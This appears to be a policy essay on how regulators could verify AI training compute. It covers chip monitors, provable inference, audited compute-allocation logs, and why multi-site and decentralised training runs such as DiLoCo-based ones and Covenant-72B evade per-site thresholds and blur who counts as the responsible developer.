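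The detector's main weakness is that it learns what permitted work looks like from a recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. It also detects only whether training is happening, not how many operations it uses, so it would suit a ban on training better than a threshold.

Cryptographic proofs have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on pacing. The method covers inference, not training. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so a company could probably prove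 only a small sample of its answers.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, sees growing interest in checking that chips only run approved models. This is probably easier than checking that training stays below a FLOP limit, but it would rule out all training on the monitored chips. Lui warns against putting all or most of the effort into this approach, since a method for checking training would let some training continue.

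### A log of everything the chips do

The United Nations' scientific advisers are more optimistic than Ansari. Their *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount of compute and its allocation as things inspectors could verify now or soon. Verifying the amount mostly means finding and counting chips, but verifying the allocation requires someone to look inside the company.

Larsen and Dean propose a system they call verified compute allocation disclosure. Each AI company would log every job on its chips, measured in chip-hours. For a research job, the log would record who ran it, when, on what type of chip, and with which code and data. It would also link the job to any AI agent that started it and to any further jobs it started. For customer use, the log would record the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the text later went into training. It would include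 transcripts unless the company had promised not to keep them.

Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into categories. In the example behind Larsen and Dean's research cap, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, customers use 19%, 4% goes to checking for misuse, 4% goes to research that does little for capabilities, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% is customer use that feeds back into training, which they count as capabilities work.

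The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects picked at random from the non-capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 26%. Readers could recognise a mislabelled project only if the company described it honestly enough.

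An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even with that incentive, but this figure is an estimate for a proposed system and doesn't come from a trial.

If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% of its compute for research might be using 21%. A cap on research compute would be weaker but would keep most of its effect. The same error would be far too large for enforcing a training threshold. At 40% utilisation, 6% of a year's compute from 100,000 H100s is about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train seven models at the EU's threshold.

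Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about what auditors can detect. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private records and depend less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, which according to Ansari would involve short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample chips. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, so an error of only 6% against a determined cheat seems optimistic.

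An auditor also needs to be independent of the company that pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. SB 27 would bring auditors in too late, because it would not require independent checks until October 2028.

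### Classifying research and comparing chips

An honest company and a competent auditor could still disagree about what a job was for. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research and that there are many edge cases. For example, one team might build difficult programming tasks to test whether a model is dangerous, and another team might later use them for reinforcement learning. The log entry for the original work would then be misleading.

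Larsen and Dean reply that the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use compute from the permitted categories to make large capability gains. But to confirm that they can't, an auditor would have to judge how useful each project's results were likely to be. The links between jobs in the log would help, because they could show when a safety project's output went into a training run.

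The shares also depend on how Epoch AI converts different chips into a common unit. It compares each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. If a chip doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but has no 8-bit mode therefore counts as half an H100, even though it could do the same work in a 16-bit training run.

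Arithmetic speed is also a poor measure of how well a chip serves customers, which often depends more on how fast the chip can read from memory. Suppose a company does research on 100,000 H100s and serves customers with 100,000 other chips, which read memory as fast as an H100 but do arithmetic at a quarter of the speed. Research then takes 80% of the company's compute if measured by arithmetic speed, but only 50% if measured by memory speed. Larsen and Dean would make companies publish their conversion ratios, so outsiders could at least see which measure a company had chosen. A regulator enforcing a cap would have to choose one measure for all companies.

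### Secrets and security

A reliable check requires detailed records that would be valuable to competitors and thieves. The Commerce Department called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. That information would have included the location of large clusters and the measures that protected model weights from theft, and the department would have kept it confidential. A company's compute log would be at least as sensitive, since it would point to the code and data behind every experiment.

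Publishing even the totals could have side effects. Larsen and Dean hope that if a company could prove it was slowing down, competitors would trust it and might slow down too. But the same disclosure could reveal that a rival was putting far more compute into research. In the race models described earlier, a developer that learns a rival is close can take fewer precautions as a result.

Auditors can work without receiving copies of everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. For checks between countries, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic between machines in a data centre. Separate computers with no outside connection would analyse the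 recordings, so the inspectors would learn the result without taking the data away. The design doesn't need chips that both countries trust.

Under some designs, secure chips would stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their licence, which would give that authority power over other countries' computing. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip would spread that power, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

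A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on an individual chip, but Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips would cost too much. So designers don't have to make tampering impossible, provided it leaves traces that inspectors can find. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacturing would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

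## Why measurement fails for distributed training runs

Most of these checks start from a particular building, cluster or cloud provider's records. But large developers already train some models at several sites at once, and a few start-ups have trained smaller ones on chips owned by dozens of strangers. Spreading out a run hardly changes the number of operations, but it makes the total much harder for an outsider to add up. When many people own the chips, it can also be unclear who should report the total.

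### Why chips need fast links

When thousands of chips train one model, they usually divide each batch of data between several copies of it. Each copy calculates how its share of the batch should change the weights. To stay identical, the copies must average these proposed changes, called gradients, before they take the next step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips update each other this way several times a second.

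There are as many gradients as weights, so each exchange is huge. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters, trained on computers with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take about eight days. The run would need about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

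Data centres use special equipment to move data quickly between chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe links that carry hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same machine and tens of gigabytes per second between machines, with delays of a few millionths of a second. These links only work over short distances or at great expense, so developers traditionally put a large run in one building. A regulator could then treat the building and the training run as more or less the same thing.

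### DiLoCo step by step

Arthur Douillard and colleagues found a way to train with much less communication, which they presented in *DiLoCo* (2023). The name is short for "distributed low-communication". The method works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of ordinary steps without contacting the others.
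3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which shows how far training has moved them.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. An "outer update" applies the average to the old shared weights, and every site starts the next round from the result.

A single weight might start at 2.00 at four sites and, after 500 steps, reach 1.90, 1.94, 1.86 and 1.90, an average decrease of 0.10. Plain averaging would set the weight to 1.90 everywhere. DiLoCo instead treats the 0.10 as a gradient and adds momentum, which pushes the weight further in the direction it has been moving. With the paper's preferred settings, a step size of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9, the first outer update lowers the weight by 0.7 × (0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10), or about 0.13, to 1.87. This method produces much better models than plain averaging.

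*DiLoCo* tested rounds of 50 to 2,000 steps and settled on 500, so the sites communicate one five-hundredth as often. Epoch AI describes the loss in performance as small. In its example, the 5,000 years of communication would shrink to about ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to about 15 months, still on a home connection. Two data centres with a 5-gigabit link would need less than a week.

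Later versions also save time by sending the model in pieces while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so the chips rarely wait for the network.

The same counting formula applies to distributed runs, provided the token count includes every site. The outer update adds a negligible amount of compute, a few operations per weight every few hundred steps.

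A distributed run may need more operations than a centralized one to produce an equally good model. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI calculates that training with eight copies of the model instead of one lowers performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. At 10,000 copies, the extrapolated penalty would be about sixfold. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no clear penalty with eight copies of models of up to 9 billion parameters, so newer methods may have removed much of it. Where a penalty remains, a compute threshold will overstate the capabilities of a model trained this way.

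### One company's sites, or many owners' chips

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates confuse a company that spreads a run over several data centres with a community that pools its chips over the internet. Both use the same methods but create different problems for a regulator.

Companies spread their runs across sites mainly because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts in 2025 and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to get in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. In April 2026, Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines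 a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

People who pool their chips usually want a capable model that no large company controls. Kryś and colleagues estimated that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. They think pooling could spread power more widely, and that owners of private data, such as recordings from cars, might let a model learn from it if the data never left their own machines.

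Kryś and colleagues call training decentralised only if it also lacks a central coordinator, but acknowledge that no project had fully achieved this. Existing projects are distinctive because many people own the chips.

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect organised in 2024, showed that a pooled run could produce a fairly large model. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At its peak, the run used 14 machines with a total of 112 H100s. The machines trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates.

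The largest decentralised run on record in 2026 is Covenant-72B, which trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could take part without asking permission. The contributors compressed their updates more than 146-fold, so they needed only 70 seconds to exchange them after every 20 minutes of training.

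| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Distance below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 170-fold |
| Consilience 40B, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35-fold |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21-fold |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 325-fold |

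Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly more than the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on almost twice as many tokens. That is a respectable result for distributed training, but LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B used only about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

Pluralis-8B, which finished in June 2026, was much smaller but used less powerful hardware. Most of its 330 contributing machines had consumer graphics cards, which can't hold a whole large model. Avraham and colleagues therefore split the model into seven parts and compressed the data a hundredfold before sending it from one part to the next over the internet.

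All four runs are far below the thresholds for the most capable models. But Consilience and Covenant-72B are above 10^23 FLOP, so the EU's lighter duties for general-purpose models could already apply to a model that dozens of strangers trained together. MIRI's draft treaty would have required approval for all four.

### How far such runs can grow

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for the leading companies' runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

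If the compute used in decentralised training grew 20-fold a year from the level of Covenant-72B, it would pass the fixed legal thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in about a year and 10^26 FLOP in less than two. This extrapolation rests on a small number of runs, and such growth would require someone to supply the chips.

Based on the batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues report, each contributor to Covenant-72B managed about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 290 simultaneous contributors, and 10^26 would take about 2,900. Covenant-72B averaged 17. Eight B200s are also far more than most hobbyists own.

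Epoch AI estimates how many chips people might contribute by looking at two other networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would add up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's miners have about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, but probably won't catch up with the leading companies this decade.

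The comparison with Folding@home may be too generous. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training are very different kinds of work, so Folding@home's speed doesn't carry over directly. If a network of that size turned only 24% of its speed into useful training, the share of peak speed that Pluralis got from its chips, it would reach 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, half the EU's threshold. Bitcoin miners buy equipment because it earns them money. A decentralised AI project would need a source of funding to pay its contributors about as well.

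For the next year or two, the runs that matter most for a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP will almost certainly be those that one company spreads across sites it owns or rents.

### A run of 10^26 FLOP at ten sites

Suppose a company trains a model with just over 10^26 FLOP at ten sites of equal size. The company uses 101,000 H100s, which run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 29 days.

| | Whole run | Each site |
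|---|---|---|
| H100s | 101,000 | 10,100 |
| Peak speed | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Power for the chips alone | 70 megawatts | 7 megawatts |
| Operations in 29 days | 10^26 | 10^25 |

Spreading a training run across several sites changes neither the legal total nor the company's duties, because both the EU and California count the operations that went into a model wherever the chips were. The company can also work out the total easily. In the system that Douillard, Rush and colleagues built, each group of chips continually sends a central coordinator the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed.

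Outsiders have a much harder job measuring a distributed run. If a run of 10^26 operations were split evenly across ten sites, an inspector at one site would find only a tenth of the chips, power use and operations. If a different cloud provider owned each site, and each alerted the authorities once a customer had used half the chip-hours needed for a 10^26 run, none of them would send an alert.

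A rule about computing clusters would not necessarily help either. The Commerce Department's 2024 definition allowed a cluster to span several buildings but required links of more than 300 gigabits per second. The links between Google DeepMind's four regions were at least 60 times slower. Under such a rule, the ten sites would probably count as ten separate clusters, each at a tenth of the reporting level. The department used fast links to identify machines that could train a model together, which made sense until DiLoCo allowed such training over slower links.

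### Finding the responsible developer

When many people own the chips, even the legal duty becomes uncertain. Covenant AI organised Covenant-72B and published the finished weights, but outside contributors did the training, and a program called a validator scored their updates and selected which ones to use. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 contributors by their identification numbers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The true figure could be higher because these numbers can pass from one person to another. They also don't show anyone's name or country.

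A similar run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could be split equally among 20 contributors. Each would supply 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below any threshold for frontier models. Lawyers could argue that the developer under California's SB 53 is the organiser, who may own no chips, or that the run has no developer.

The organiser would probably have too little revenue for SB 53's main duties to apply anyway. Rules based on research spending could also miss the organiser, because contributors pay for their own chips and electricity, so its own budget could be tiny.

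The EU's approach is better suited to this case, because its duties fall on whoever places the model on the market. For Covenant-72B, that would presumably be Covenant AI. But Avraham and colleagues at the start-up Pluralis Research want to train models whose complete weights nobody ever holds. The contributors would own such a model jointly, and there might be no file for anyone to release.

Pluralis-8B was a long way from that. Pluralis alone ran the first and last parts of the model and had machines working on every other part. It also stored regular copies of the weights, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model. A program called the Authorizer checked each new machine's hardware and software, then assigned it a part of the model. Anyone who wanted to know about this run could have asked Pluralis.

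### Discarded work and mixed chips

Some of the work done in a decentralised run is also never used in the finished model. An average of 24.4 contributors were active in each round of Covenant-72B's training, but the organisers' system used updates from an average of only 16.9. It rejected the other updates because they failed a check, scored poorly or exceeded the limit of 20 per round.

The published token count seems to leave out this rejected work. Multiplying the batch size by the number of steps and the number of accepted contributors gives about 1.2 trillion tokens, close to the reported 1.1 trillion. If the other contributors each did as much computation as the accepted ones, the chips performed about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP in total, compared with 4.8 × 10^23 for the accepted updates alone.

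It is unclear which figure a regulator should use. The European Commission's rule on discarded synthetic data implies that a good update should count even if it narrowly lost to a better one. But a faulty or copied update adds nothing to the model's capabilities. The figures differ by far more than the Commission's 30% margin of error, so organisers would need a clear rule. Contributors who train on the same data are an easier case, because a token counts every time the model trains on it.

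Even work that the system accepts can vary in value. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on eight groups of chips of two different types. In one version, the coordinator merged updates as soon as a single group was ready. In another, it waited briefly so that slower groups could join. The average score on image tests was 25.7 without the wait and 37.0 with it. Records of chip use would not have revealed the difference, because the chips were busy the whole time in both versions.

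Mixed hardware makes compute estimates based on chip-hours less accurate. The Pluralis-8B training run used several kinds of graphics card, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. Utilisation ranged from 19% in one part of the model to 39% in another, and averaged 24%. An outsider who assumed 40%, a reasonable figure for a data centre, would have overestimated the total compute by about two-thirds.

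Epoch AI may have overestimated the effective speed of Covenant AI's network in December 2025, when it put the figure at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The figures from Lidin and colleagues imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s and three months of training. Perhaps Epoch AI started from the chips' peak speed, which contributors rarely come near.

Calculating compute from the model's design avoids most of this trouble because it doesn't require knowing what kind of card each contributor had. For Pluralis-8B, six times the parameters times the tokens gives 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, while Avraham and colleagues report 3.1 × 10^22. The formula omits attention calculations, which probably explain most of the gap.

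This shortcut works less well for reinforcement learning, which suits scattered chips because they only have to send back finished attempts. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as those that trained on them, so contributors supplied about 80% of the total. The system discarded any group of attempts that were no use for training, but the EU would still count the compute used to generate them, so the organiser would need a record of every attempt.

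### Several jurisdictions

The EU's rules apply to any model on its market, even if it was trained entirely in Texas or Singapore, but they are harder to enforce when training is decentralised. The Commission can demand records from the provider, who may not have them. A contributor in another country who has sold nothing in Europe has no obvious duty to supply them.

Stopping a run raises the same difficulty. If the ten-site company received an emergency order under California's AB 1, it could switch off all ten sites. But an order that reached only the owner of one site would slow the run by about a tenth. Low-communication methods are designed to keep training when sites drop out. When a large group of machines left the Pluralis-8B run at about the same time, training recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone stepping in.

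Kryś and colleagues worry that a fully decentralised network would have no off switch. Today an order to the organiser would probably stop a training run, because someone still runs the software that admits contributors or picks their updates. If a project removed that role, governments would have to find the contributors one by one, and each government could act only against those in its own territory.

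### Adding up the sites

For a single company, the simplest remedy is to require one report per model that lists each site's chips, hours of use and tokens processed. The company already has these figures. An auditor could check that they add up to the declared total and compare a few with the records of the site or cloud provider.

This places little burden on the company but makes more work for the auditor, who has ten sites to visit instead of one. It also fails if the company leaves a site off the list. Someone would have to combine the records of several cloud providers to notice the omission, and Ansari points out that such records don't cover chips on a developer's own premises.

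Cloud providers could at least check the identity and ultimate owners of their large customers, so that a regulator could recognise when two accounts belong to the same company. Ansari thinks each provider could do this fairly soon, but that coordinating them would be harder. Competing providers won't want to share lists of their biggest customers with each other, so sending the lists to a regulator would make more sense. Kryś and colleagues consider progress on identity checks and monitoring too slow for the risk.

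### Duties on releasers and organisers

Placing a duty on whoever releases the model avoids the problem of unknown contributors. A regulator doesn't have to trace 70 people if one company must document the model before offering it to the public, as the EU already requires.

The main drawback is that the duty starts when training is almost over or already finished, too late for early notice or for protecting the weights during the run. The person who uploads a model may also be a volunteer with no money for safety tests and no access to the training records.

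It would therefore be sensible to put a duty on the organiser as well. The law could define the organiser as whoever sets the model's size and decides which contributors or updates to accept. An organiser knows the planned number of parameters and tokens before the run begins, and can multiply them to estimate the training compute without knowing anything about the chips. Covenant AI, for instance, had a token target and changed its training schedule to reach it when fewer contributors joined than it had hoped.

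Such a rule would burden open projects with little money, and some might move to a country without it. Others might try harder to do without an organiser. But at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the rule would not yet affect any of the projects in the table.

### Registers of large chip holdings

A government could also register chips. Low-communication training lets people use chips in more places, but it doesn't reduce the number they need. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful, and a register would remain useful too.

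How well a chip registry works depends on the smallest holding that must be registered. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. If owners had to register holdings of 1,000 H100s or more, the registry would have at most about 15,700 entries, and probably far fewer. Each site in the ten-site example has ten times that minimum and would have to be registered. Covenant-72B's contributors would not need to register if they each had only the required eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s.

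The limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 16 H100s, would just cover those contributors. But at that level the register could in theory have almost a million entries, mostly universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses that have nothing to do with large training runs. Owners would have to report every sale, and officials would have to keep up with the reports. Even then, the register would miss most of the people who trained Pluralis-8B, unless it also included anyone with a good gaming graphics card.
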